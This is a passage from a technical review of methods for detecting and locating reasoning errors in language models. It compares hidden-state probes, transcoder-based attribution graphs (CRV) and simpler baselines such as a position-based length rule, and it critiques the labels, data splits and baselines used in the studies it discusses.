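| Near miss | 5% | 9% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The miss rates are high partly because the probe predicts failure only when it puts the chance of success below 50%. More than 80% of all the traces were correct, so reaching that cutoff takes strong evidence. A higher cutoff would catch more failures of every type but also cause more false alarms.

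The difference between PITs and near misses doesn't depend on the cutoff, however. A random PIT gets a higher confidence score than a random near miss 76% of the time at 8B and 67% of the time at 4B. One possible but untested explanation is that in a PIT the model has settled on its wrong answer, which may leave hidden states much like those of a model that has settled on a right one.

Much of the difference comes from other properties of the traces. Subhnil and colleagues fitted a model of the misses that controlled for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best reachable value at step 0. The gap between PITs and near misses shrank from 35 percentage points to 12.5 at 8B, and from 22 to 3.7 at 4B. They had decided in advance to count only a gap above 8 points as an effect, so the finding holds only for the 8B model. They also didn't measure which failures their text classifier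 misses, so the pattern may not be specific to hidden states.

A second probe ranked the two types in the opposite order. It read the same hidden states, but on incorrect traces it was trained to predict the rollout rate at each point checked instead of the final label. It scored a random PIT above a random near miss only 40% of the time at 8B and 36% at 4B. The new target probably explains the reversal, because a near miss is defined as having a rollout rate above 0.1 at the last point checked, and a PIT doesn't. But the two probes also differed in which steps they could attend to, how they weighted the steps and how long they trained, and Subhnil and colleagues didn't test these differences separately. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that the failures with the lowest confidence scores are the hopeless ones.

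### Telling hopeless problems from ruined traces

The confidence probe misses capability gaps and PITs about equally often, so Subhnil and colleagues built a separate classifier to tell them apart. It uses transcoder features, as CRV does, but doesn't use a graph. For one incorrect trace per problem, they add up the activity of each feature in layers 19 to 24 over all tokens. They record a 1 if the total is in the top tenth for that feature and a 0 otherwise, compress these 983,040 ones and zeros to 256 numbers, and fit a logistic regression.

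| AUROC, capability gap or PIT | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Hidden states, same layers and method | 0.580 | 0.646 |
| Best baseline without hidden states | 0.618 | 0.666 |

The baselines used the question, the text and length of the trace, and the model's token probabilities. The classifier's lead over these baselines is 0.055 at 8B, just above the 0.05 threshold, and 0.049 at 4B, just below it. In practice, both results show the same small but real improvement. Transcoder features may do better than hidden states simply because there are at least 40 times as many, and no one has tested this with a random encoding of the same size.

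The classifier is useful only once someone knows that the answer is wrong. Part of its success may come from detecting hard problems, since whether a model has a capability gap depends largely on the problem.

Other work shows how difficult it is to judge the attempt itself and not just the problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that attempted the same tasks repeatedly. Early in a run, several kinds of monitor, including hidden-state probes, separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping bad runs early helped only once this AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

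Token probabilities also contain some information about the type of failure. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) grouped failed problems by the token probabilities in their traces, without using the text. New attempts solved 65% of the problems in one group and 40% in another. Its categories don't match the three types here, because a new attempt can fix both PITs and near misses.

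### Finding the failing step

Failing steps tend to come late. The median is 70% of the way through the trace at 4B and 75% at 8B. A verifier could therefore do fairly well by ignoring the reasoning and always pointing to the same relative position. Subhnil and colleagues call this the length rule:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

L is the number of steps, and f is a constant fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the failing step, so this one is a hit if the failing step is anywhere from 13 to 17.

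One probe predicted the failing step directly from the hidden states of a completed trace. Other probes predicted the rollout rate or the final answer at each step, and a fixed rule converted those predictions into a location for the failure. The smaller test set for Qwen3-4B has its own labels, based on half as many rollouts per point.

| Model and test set | Probe trained to predict | Probe's hits | Length rule's hits |
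|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, larger set | failing step | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B, smaller set | failing step | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 4B, part of smaller set | rollout rate | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| 4B, part of smaller set | final answer | 30.4% | 48.1% |
| 8B, larger set | rollout rate | 42.9% | 50.3% |

On the larger 4B set, the probe trained on failing steps did worse than the length rule in all ten training runs. The probes trained on rollout rates also predicted those rates poorly. At 8B, their average error was 0.126, compared with 0.109 for always predicting zero.

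The hidden states seem to contain some information about where the failure occurred. The best probe and the length rule disagreed on about a third of the PITs, and each was right about equally often. Averaging five versions of that probe beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setup, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.0. Under another setup it led by 1.7 points, which could be chance.

The results might be better with less noisy labels. With eight rollouts, one success gives a rate of 0.125 and none gives 0, so a single lucky continuation can determine which step is labeled as the failing one. When Subhnil and colleagues relabeled 815 PITs with different numbers of rollouts, 84 changed failure type. The best reachable value was usually already low just before the failing step, which suggests that many PITs decline gradually instead of collapsing at one step. Bulut's results also fit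 poorly with a sharp turning point, since 55 of 148 partial traces with mixed results after four attempts still had three to five successes after eight.

The alignment mistake described earlier could also make a probe read the wrong step. The result covers only one family of models, hard mathematics, two neighboring layers and one token per step. At 8B, Subhnil and colleagues didn't test the probe trained on failing steps. They also didn't try transcoder features for localization, although these had worked better than hidden states for distinguishing failure types.

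### What a partial trace can't determine

Subhnil and colleagues prove that a developer cannot always find the failing step while the model is still writing, because the best reachable value depends on later steps. Those steps depend on which tokens the model samples.

Suppose two incorrect traces begin with the same two steps as the invented trace above. In the first, the model partly recovers at step 3, so the failing step is 4. In the second, it never recovers, so the failing step is 2. After step 2, a probe receives identical hidden states in both cases and must give both traces the same score, although the best reachable value is 0.25 in the first and 0 in the second.

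In general, a probe can recover the value exactly from a partial trace sₜ only if Var(V*ₜ | sₜ) = 0, meaning that every incorrect trace that begins with sₜ has the same best reachable value. Changing the labels or the training loss doesn't remove this limit. A probe could still predict the average value, which might be good enough in practice.

A probe trained to predict at every step whether the final answer will be correct can at best learn the average chance of success given the hidden states so far. In the example, its ideal score after step 2 would be close to zero, even if the model then recovered.

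The proof doesn't explain why the probes lost to the length rule. Subhnil and colleagues didn't measure how much the best reachable value varies between traces with the same beginning. The limit also doesn't apply to their best probe, because it read completed traces. The failing step is the one after the last step with a rollout rate above 0.1, so the rates along a completed trace determine it exactly.

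### The first invalid step is a different target

PRMs usually look for the first invalid step, which may not be the failing step. In attempt A at the pen problem, step 2 is the first invalid step, because the model writes 48 − 15 = 31. Two of eight rollouts still succeed after step 2, but none succeed after step 3, so step 3 is the failing step even though its addition is correct. Attempt B has the same invalid step but ends with the right answer, so it has no failing step. A perfect detector of invalid steps could therefore do badly on Subhnil and colleagues' test, so their negative result doesn't show that hidden states are useless for finding invalid steps.

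Long traces also complicate the search for invalid steps, because the model may later correct an early mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) suggests judging only the steps the model has not retracted.

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, report more success with hidden states on this target. They average the hidden states in each step and treat the averages as a path, which they expect to jump away from the correct steps at the first error. A "teacher" network measures the jump relative to the correct steps of the same trace, so it requires labels for which steps are correct and can't be used as a verifier. A "student" network learns to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone.

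| First-error accuracy | ProcessBench | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs the labels) | 68.7% | 88.4% |
| Student | 34.4% | 92.9% |
| Linear probe | 24.4% | 68.8% |
| Token entropy | 46.3% | 43.8% |

The student is excellent on PRM800K but worse than token entropy on ProcessBench. Position may explain part of the PRM800K result. If the solutions stop at the first error, as human labels often do, the error is always the last step, and the student could learn this because it reads the whole trace. Alvarez and Baheri don't compare the student with a rule based on position, so it isn't clear how much of its accuracy comes from the content of the reasoning.

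The text of a trace can also be used to find where it goes wrong. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest "wrong commitment", such as a false assumption that shapes everything after it. They gave a language model the correct answer and had it label these points, then trained Qwen3-4B to find them from the text alone. Of the wrong commitments, 44% fell in the first fifth of the trace, much earlier than most failing steps. Both findings can be true, because a model can make a false assumption early and lose its last chance of noticing it much later.

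Chen and colleagues tested their localizer by restarting the model from just before the predicted point. With gpt-oss-20B, 17.5% of these restarts reached the right answer, compared with 6.7% from later points where the model was checking its work and 4.3% from random points. They also compared the full method with cutting the trace at a fixed fraction of its length, which is similar to the length rule. Across four benchmarks, the full method's accuracy with Qwen3-4B was 56.4%, compared with 54.1% for the best fixed cut. With gpt-oss-20B, it was 73.9%, compared with 73.1%. With gpt-oss-120B, the method did slightly worse than ordinary sampling on average.

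Restarting partway through also requires a correct beginning, which weak models often don't produce. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failures by a model that was right 27.8% of the time. Only a third of the failures contained a false equation that could be located, and in about half of those it was in the first step. At most 16% of the failures therefore had a correct beginning that a repair could preserve.

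## How is a computational graph of a reasoning step built?

A probe can show that hidden states differ between right and wrong steps, but it doesn't trace how the model arrived at those states. CRV tries to trace this by building an attribution graph for each step. The graph estimates how the input tokens and the model's active features led to its next token.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes an attribution graph that is easy to read. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3-14B writes "an" next. In the graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an", so the model had apparently represented the noun before it wrote the article.

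A "graph of a trace" can also mean a much simpler map of the logical links between written steps. For attempt A at the pen problem, this map has three nodes, with an edge from step 1 to step 2 because step 2 uses the 48. Anyone can draw it from the text, so a verifier that relies on it is output-based. An attribution graph describes what happened inside the network and can have thousands of nodes for a single step.

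### From neurons to features

An MLP contains units called neurons, each of which computes one number. Neurons make poor nodes for a graph because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. If one neuron responds both to subtraction and to French place names, for example, its activity during a calculation is hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely reason, called superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

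Researchers therefore train a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. A sparse autoencoder converts a list of activations to features and reconstructs the list from them. It can show what the model represents at one point, but not how an MLP turned its input into its output. A transcoder has a similar structure but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP, and its features describe part of the computation.

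CRV's transcoders work in two stages:

f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc))

m̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, f is the list of feature activations and m̂ is the predicted output. Each row of W_enc holds the input pattern that activates one feature, and each column of W_dec holds what that feature adds to the output. The two b terms are constants. Training minimizes the squared error ‖m − m̂‖², where m is the MLP's real output.

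TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, activations of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. Without such a limit, the transcoder could mix thousands of features for every token, and individual features might have no clear meaning. Instead of using TopK, Ameisen and colleagues add a penalty for active features to the training loss, which lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

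Zhao and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10 billion tokens of web text. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, 32 times the length of a hidden state, and keeps 128 of them active for each token. An extra loss term revived any feature that had stayed inactive for 10 million tokens. Because the model is a chat model, they also tried training the transcoders further on chat conversations, but this improved some of CRV's results and worsened others, so they kept the original transcoders.

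The paper's appendix describes the transcoders as reading the hidden state before the MLP and reconstructing the hidden state after it. The released configuration on Hugging Face instead specifies the MLP's own input and output, which is the usual definition.

### Making the rest of the model linear

Measuring how much one feature contributed to another is easier when contributions add up. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so a feature's contribution remains available to later layers. But two operations between one feature and another are nonlinear. Attention uses weights that depend on the hidden states to determine how much information passes to each token from earlier ones. Normalization divides the hidden state by a measure of its size before each block uses it.

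Researchers run the model once on the text, record the attention weights and normalization divisors, and treat them as constants. If a token gives an earlier token an attention weight of 0.5, that weight stays at 0.5, so doubling what the earlier token supplies doubles its contribution. The transcoders already replace the nonlinear MLPs, so fixing these values makes every direct path from one feature to another linear.

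The transcoders also make mistakes, which the graph handles by adding an error term for each layer and token:

e = m − m̂

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which applies CRV's approach to computer code, defines e as the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's prediction. Adding e to the prediction restores the real output, so the rebuilt model matches the original exactly on the text being analysed.

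Without the correction, errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested uncorrected replacements of an 18-layer model on text whose next token the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement, which used cross-layer transcoders whose features can write to all later layers, predicted the same token as the original only half the time. Transcoders that each write to a single layer, as CRV's do, matched the original less often.

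### Nodes and edges

The finished graph has four types of node: input tokens, active features, error terms and output logits. The edge from node i to node j has the weight

wᵢⱼ = aᵢ · (v_in,jᵀ Jᵢⱼ v_out,i)

- aᵢ is the activation of the source node. For a token or an error term it is 1.
- v_out,i is the vector that the source writes to the hidden state. For a feature, this is its column of W_dec.
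- Jᵢⱼ is a matrix that converts a change in the hidden state at the source's layer and token into the resulting change at the target's. It adds up all the routes through frozen attention and through the hidden state itself, and excludes routes through other features, which have edges of their own.
- v_in,j is the vector that the target reads from the hidden state, and ᵀ marks a dot product with it. For a feature, this is its row of W_enc, and for a logit, it is the vector that the model uses to score that token.

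For example, a feature with an activation of 2 might write the vector (1, 2) per unit of activation. If a single attention head carries half of this vector to the target's token, the target receives (0.5, 1) per unit. If the target reads (1, 1), the dot product is 1.5 and the edge weight is 2 × 1.5 = 3.0.

The weights of the edges into a node add up to its input, apart from constants. Hanna and Ameisen note that these values are exact as long as the attention patterns and normalization divisors don't change. An edge therefore describes the model near one particular input. A large change could activate features that the graph doesn't contain.

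### Pruning a small graph

Suppose the model has written "48 − 15 =" in attempt A and is about to write "31". In an invented graph, three nodes contribute to the logit for "31".

| Node | Contribution | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, subtraction | 3.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Feature 2, numbers in the thirties | 1.5 | 30% | 90% |
| Error term | 0.5 | 10% | 100% |

CRV keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. The subtraction feature alone accounts for less than that, so CRV also keeps the second feature. It prunes the error term, which represents a part of the MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The remaining graph covers 90% of the influence, and the 10% that came from the error term is still unexplained.

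This follows the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, the software on GitHub that CRV uses. The software keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches the threshold. The pseudocode by Ameisen and colleagues stops before crossing the threshold, so it would keep only the subtraction feature. The difference is negligible in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

Most nodes in a real graph also act through other nodes. To count these indirect effects, the method takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence over paths of every length is

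B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If the subtraction feature supplies half of the second feature's input, for example, its influence on the logit rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. Taking absolute values means that a feature that lowers the logit counts as much as one that raises it.

Error terms can also act indirectly, through features. If earlier error terms supply a fifth of the subtraction feature's input, they account for another 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 of the influence, and the unexplained share grows from 10% to 25%. Ameisen and colleagues call the remaining 0.75 the replacement score, the share of influence that traces back to the input tokens through features. In one of their examples, the score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with one transcoder per layer, so 63% of the influence in the per-layer graph came from error terms.

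A more lenient measure, completeness, gives partial credit for each influential node whose direct inputs are mostly features or tokens. Ameisen and colleagues show how pruning affects completeness in a graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym, counting pruned nodes as unexplained.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
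| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Zhao and colleagues report neither score for CRV. They show that the transcoders' training loss levelled off, but this doesn't indicate how much of a typical reasoning step the graphs explain.

CRV's graphs also leave out most features before pruning begins. Each token has up to 128 active features in each of 32 layers, or 4,096 in total, so a text of 200 tokens has up to about 819,000. CRV includes at most 4,096 feature nodes in the whole graph, about 0.5% of that total. It traces influence back from ten possible next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability.

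### Does CRV keep the error terms?

Judging by the published code, the CRV graphs appear to include error terms, although the paper's main text lists only tokens, features and logits as nodes. Zhao and colleagues build the graphs with circuit-tracer, and the library's documentation on PyPI, *circuit-tracer*, lists error nodes among the sources of influence. According to Meta's model card, *TopK Transcoder Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, CRV needs a modified copy of the library because the original didn't yet support TopK.

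The paper's appendix gives more direct evidence that the modified copy keeps error nodes, because their number and influence are inputs to CRV's classifier. The appendix describes them as the model's "direct pass-through states". In the method that circuit-tracer implements, error nodes are the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

### Turning a graph into classifier inputs

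Graphs of different steps have different nodes, so CRV summarizes each one as a fixed list of numbers. These fall into three families.

| Family | Typical inputs | Example from the pruned pen graph |
|---|---|---|
| Global statistics | number of feature nodes, probability of the top token, entropy | 2 feature nodes |
| Node activation and influence | mean and maximum activation, influence of error nodes, active features per layer | mean activation of 1.5, if the features' activations are 2 and 1 |
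| Topology | density, centrality, length of the shortest path from a token to a logit | density of 0.33 |

Density is the number of edges divided by the number possible, |E| / (|V|(|V| − 1)), where E is the set of edges and V the set of nodes. Without the tokens, the pruned graph has two edges among three nodes, so its density is 2/6. Centrality measures whether the graph depends on a few hubs. Betweenness centrality, for instance, is based on how many shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node.

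A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, then predicts from these numbers whether the step is wrong. The numbers don't encode what the features mean, so replacing the subtraction feature in the pen graph with an addition feature that had the same activation and edges would leave the classifier's inputs unchanged.

Some inputs may also reflect things other than the structure of the computation. Top-token probability and entropy are ordinary output-based scores. The total number of active features, which Zhao and colleagues present as highly predictive on GSM8K, may mostly measure text length. TopK keeps the same number of features for every token, so a total over the text so far would be roughly 4,096 times its number of tokens.

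The influence of error nodes is also ambiguous. He et al. divide the total weight of edges from error nodes by the total from features, which gives 0.5/4.5 = 0.11 for the pen graph before pruning. They suggest that a high ratio points to fragile reasoning, but it could also mean that the text is unlike the transcoder's training data. When Ameisen et al. graphed a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, although the model correctly refused.

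### Choosing which token to explain

Each graph explains the model's prediction at one position in the text, so CRV requires choosing a position for each step. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the step (the "after" position) with the last token before the step, which for the first step is the end of the question. They used the "after" position in their main experiments.

| Task | AUROC, before / after | AUPR, before / after | FPR@95, before / after |
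|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.687 / 0.759 | 0.018 / 0.010 | 77.4% / 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 0.860 / 0.925 | 0.12 / 0.29 | 47.9% / 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 0.703 / 0.702 | 0.162 / 0.143 | 85.3% / 79.6% |

The later position does better in only five of the nine comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues call its advantage "clear and consistent". It is clearly better on arithmetic. On GSM8K, the AUROCs are practically equal, so access to the finished step did not help CRV rank wrong steps above right ones.

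The earlier graph can't contain traces of an error the model hasn't made yet, so its AUROC of 0.860 on arithmetic must come from signs that an error is likely, such as a complicated expression still to be simplified.

The later graph has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't directly trace how the model arrived at the step's answer. If step 2 of attempt A ends with the wrong number, "31", the graph at that token traces how the model predicted the next token, perhaps a line break. The model predicted "31" one position earlier, at the equals sign. Attention can carry information about the calculation forward, so the later graph may still contain signs of the error. Zhao and colleagues did not test the position just before the answer.

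### What the graph leaves out

Because the method freezes attention, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that attention selected that word because it had followed "Aunt". This is a serious limitation for studying reasoning errors. If a model subtracts 12 pens instead of 15, the graph may trace the 12 back to the question without showing why the model took the wrong number.

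The graph also leaves out inactive features. A calculation may fail because a feature that should have been active was not, and the graph has no node for that feature. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such features by comparing pairs of prompts and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. CRV graphs each step separately, so it doesn't make this comparison.

Even the paths in the graph may differ from the original model's, since a transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by switching features off in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same change to the original model and to the rebuilt one, and found that the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably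 over further layers. These results come from cross-layer transcoders on another model, so CRV's graphs could be more or less faithful.

The graph's shape, including the path lengths and node counts that CRV uses, depends partly on the type of transcoder that supplies the features. For one analogy about capital cities, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 edges with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. The per-layer graph included a seven-step chain made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoders reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

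Transcoders can also split a concept into too many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. Similarly, the graphs of two reasoning steps that use the same operation could have different nodes.

Another option is to model only what training changed. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) keep a base model's MLPs and train a small transcoder beside each one to imitate the difference between the base model and its reasoning version. The adapters need at most about ten active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. In a distilled reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace hesitation words such as "wait" to about 2.5% of the adapter features. These graphs are easier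 to read, but computation inherited from the base model, perhaps including ordinary subtraction, does not appear as features.

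## Do graph features detect errors better than simpler signals?

CRV beat every baseline that Zhao and colleagues tested, on all three tasks and all three measures. It is less clear how much of its lead comes from the graph, because the probes in the comparison were unusually weak and some of CRV's inputs don't require a graph.

### Steps and labels

CRV needs a record of the model's internal computation, which existing sets of labeled solutions don't include, so Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write new solutions for three tasks. The two synthetic tasks are evaluating arithmetic expressions, which combine single-digit integers by addition, subtraction and multiplication, as in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), and Boolean expressions, which combine True and False with "and", "or" and "not". Each expression has 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators. There are 10,000 different expressions of each type and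 size, except for Boolean expressions with 3 operators, because fewer than 10,000 exist. The third task is the GSM8K test set.

A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, judged whether each step was correct, given the problem, the correct answer and the earlier steps. On the synthetic tasks, a program also checked each step. Llama 3.1 8B had to write out what remained of the expression after each step, and the program checked that its value hadn't changed. For example, after the step 3 + 5 = 8 in (3 + 5) × 2, the remaining expression should be 8 × 2, which still equals 16. Zhao and colleagues kept a step only if both checks gave it the same label. GSM8K steps are in ordinary language, so only the larger model labeled them.

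To test the judge, four of the paper's authors labeled about 700 steps from 100 synthetic expressions. They agreed with one another on 87.3% of steps, and their consensus agreed with the judge on 84.1%. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.42 among the humans and 0.26 between the humans and the judge. The judge agreed with the humans 84.1% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 78.5% that this kappa implies for random labeling with the same proportions of right and wrong.

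Most of the disagreements were about steps after a first error. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded everything after the first wrong step in each trace, so the remaining labels are probably better than these figures suggest. They also reviewed some of the GSM8K labels by hand but give no agreement figure for them.

The number of labeled errors can be compared with the number of wrong final answers, which follows from the model's reported accuracy.

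| Task | Labeled steps | Share wrong | Wrong steps (approx.) | Wrong final answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 250 | at least 3,890 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 1,870 | 9,250 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 580 | 319 |

Each trace's data end at its first wrong step, so a trace can contribute at most one error. About four out of five wrong-answer traces in arithmetic, and more than nine out of ten in Boolean logic, must therefore contain no labeled error. The agreement rule probably removed most of these traces. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule tends to filter out ambiguous errors, so CRV's synthetic results may apply only to the clearest mistakes.

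GSM8K has the opposite problem, with about 260 more labeled errors than wrong answers. The judge must therefore have found a wrong step in at least a quarter of the 1,000 solutions that ended correctly. The experts who labeled *ProcessBench* found a wrong step in only 3.5% of such solutions. Different models wrote the two sets of solutions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the judge marked many sound steps as wrong. (Alternatively, some GSM8K traces may continue past their first error.) Mislabeled steps would probably lower the scores of all the verifiers, and CRV may have learned to predict some of the judge's mistakes.

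### CRV's results

The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong steps.

| Verifier | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Best output-based score | 0.588 (maximum probability) | 0.765 (energy) | 0.626 (energy) |
| Best untrained hidden-state score | 0.536 (CoT-Kinetics) | 0.694 (CoE-C) | 0.565 (CoT-Kinetics) |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
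| MLP probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |

CRV's lead is largest on the synthetic tasks. In arithmetic, CRV led in separate tests on expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators, so it wasn't just distinguishing long expressions from short ones. Zhao and colleagues left out expressions with three operators because the model made too few mistakes on them.

The GSM8K result is too weak for practical error detection. To catch 63 of the 66 errors in 1,000 steps, CRV must also flag about 744 of the 934 correct steps. A person checking the 807 flagged steps would find errors in 8% of them, compared with 6.6% of all steps. Energy would raise about 806 false alarms to catch as many errors. In arithmetic, 1,000 steps contain about 12 errors, and CRV catches 11 of them with 366 false alarms, compared with 626 for the best baseline.

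The Boolean result is imprecise because a fifth of the data contains only about 50 errors. By a standard approximation, the AUROC of 0.759 has a margin of error of about 0.08. CRV's lead of 0.17 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The results also varied by classifier. On the same Boolean graph data, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.764, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had 0.617. But the random forest had the highest AUPR, at 0.045, compared with 0.010 for the gradient boosting classifier in the main results.

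On GSM8K, gradient boosting was the weakest of the three classifiers on every measure, and logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.738. CRV's published lead on this dataset therefore doesn't come from choosing the best classifier after seeing the results.

### Why were the probes so weak?

The CRV paper's probes were barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56. Yuan and colleagues trained a linear probe on a Llama 3.1 8B model that had an AUROC of 0.703 in cross-validation on the 100 training problems and 0.811 on 200 new MATH problems. Their probe had an easier target, because it predicted whether a whole trace ended in the right answer, which depends heavily on the problem's difficulty. But among attempts at the same problem, its scores still corresponded to an AUROC of roughly 0.69, well above those of the CRV paper's probes.

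Averaging the hidden states over each step may also have diluted the signal, though Zhao and colleagues got slightly worse results with the last token alone.

Wrong steps are rare in the data, but their scarcity can't be the whole explanation. If four fifths of the GSM8K steps were used for training, the probes had about 460 wrong steps to learn from, while Yuan and colleagues' probe learned from 100 traces, about 54 of them wrong. The imbalance between correct and wrong steps may have been a bigger obstacle, especially on the Boolean task, where roughly 200 of the 100,000 training steps were wrong.

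The choice of layer also suggests something went wrong. On Boolean expressions and GSM8K, both probes did best on layer 0, the token embeddings. At this layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is, so the average over a step works much like a word count. A probe trained on that average uses none of the model's computation and has no access to the question or the earlier steps.

One explanation is that the validation data were too small to identify a better layer. A validation set of 10,000 Boolean steps, for example, would contain only about 20 errors. The search for the best MLP probe covered 1,920 combinations of layer and training settings, so the winning combination could easily have scored best by chance.

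The arithmetic results show that the hidden states contained more information than the probes extracted. Energy is computed from the logits, which depend only on the final hidden state, and it had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.54 for the probes. The probes may never have been given that hidden state, because the search covered layers 0 (the embeddings) to 31, and the model has 32 layers after the embeddings.

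Probes can also detect errors in single steps. The probe that Ni and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B had an AUPR almost four times that of random guessing. On CRV's GSM8K data, the probes' AUPR was only 1.2 to 1.3 times that of random guessing. The models, problems and labels all differ, but CRV would have to outperform a stronger probe to show that graphs reveal more than hidden states do.

CRV's classifier may also have been easier to train because it has fewer inputs. It takes about 55 numbers per step, going by the paper's list, while a linear probe takes 4,096. When there are few errors to learn from, a classifier with fewer inputs can do better even if those inputs contain less information. Training a probe on hidden states compressed to about 55 numbers would test this.

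### Inputs that don't need a graph

CRV's classifier can combine top-token probability and entropy with everything else it receives, while as baselines these scores have to work alone.

In an ICLR 2026 poster, Zhao and colleagues compare correct and incorrect GSM8K steps on five graph measurements. The largest difference (Cohen's d = 0.855) is in the total number of active features, which probably measures text length. The totals range from about 0.5 to 2 million, which corresponds to roughly 120 to 490 tokens.

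If both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, a d of 0.855 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73, which is higher than CRV's 0.702. The conversion is rough, but counting tokens might detect errors on GSM8K about as well as CRV does. Zhao and colleagues didn't include length as a baseline.

Length could predict errors because harder problems tend to have longer questions and solutions, and because a wrong step is always the last one kept from its trace, so it tends to have more text before it. The second effect is probably small. If 44% of traces contained an error, equally likely at each of seven steps, a step's position alone would give an AUROC of about 0.55. CRV's results on GSM8K also fit length as an explanation. The graph from just before a step predicted errors as well as the graph from its end, and most of the text that determines the length is already there before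 the step begins.

Zhao and colleagues tested the three families of inputs by removing one at a time, on arithmetic only.

| Inputs | AUROC | AUPR | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 0.925 | 0.289 | 37.1% |
| Without global statistics | 0.896 | 0.244 | 44.5% |
| Without node activation and influence | 0.883 | 0.233 | 49.1% |
| Without topology | 0.909 | 0.268 | 39.2% |

Removing the topology features lowers AUROC the least, by 0.016, and CRV without them still beats energy by more than 0.14. Most of CRV's performance in arithmetic therefore doesn't depend on measurements of the graph's shape.

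The other two families mix different kinds of information. Influence scores require a graph, but activation values require only the transcoders, and token probabilities require neither. Removing a whole family can't show how much each kind contributes, and the remaining families may make up for its loss. Comparing CRV with a classifier that uses only length, token probability and entropy would show how much CRV's other features add.

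### The data split and the missing text verifiers

It isn't clear whether steps from the same problem appear in both the training and test data. Zhao and colleagues report a random 80/20 split of the synthetic data but don't say whether they split it by step or by problem, and they describe no split for GSM8K. In their repository's README, they recommend scikit-learn for training the classifier but don't describe a split there either. They also give commands for reproducing the untrained baselines but not the two probes.

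Splitting the data by step would probably matter less here than in many studies. Each trace has at most one wrong step, so a classifier that recognized a problem from the training data would learn little about which of that problem's other steps were wrong. It could still learn which kinds of expression are difficult. Splitting by problem would remove any doubt about whether recognizing problems helped the classifier.

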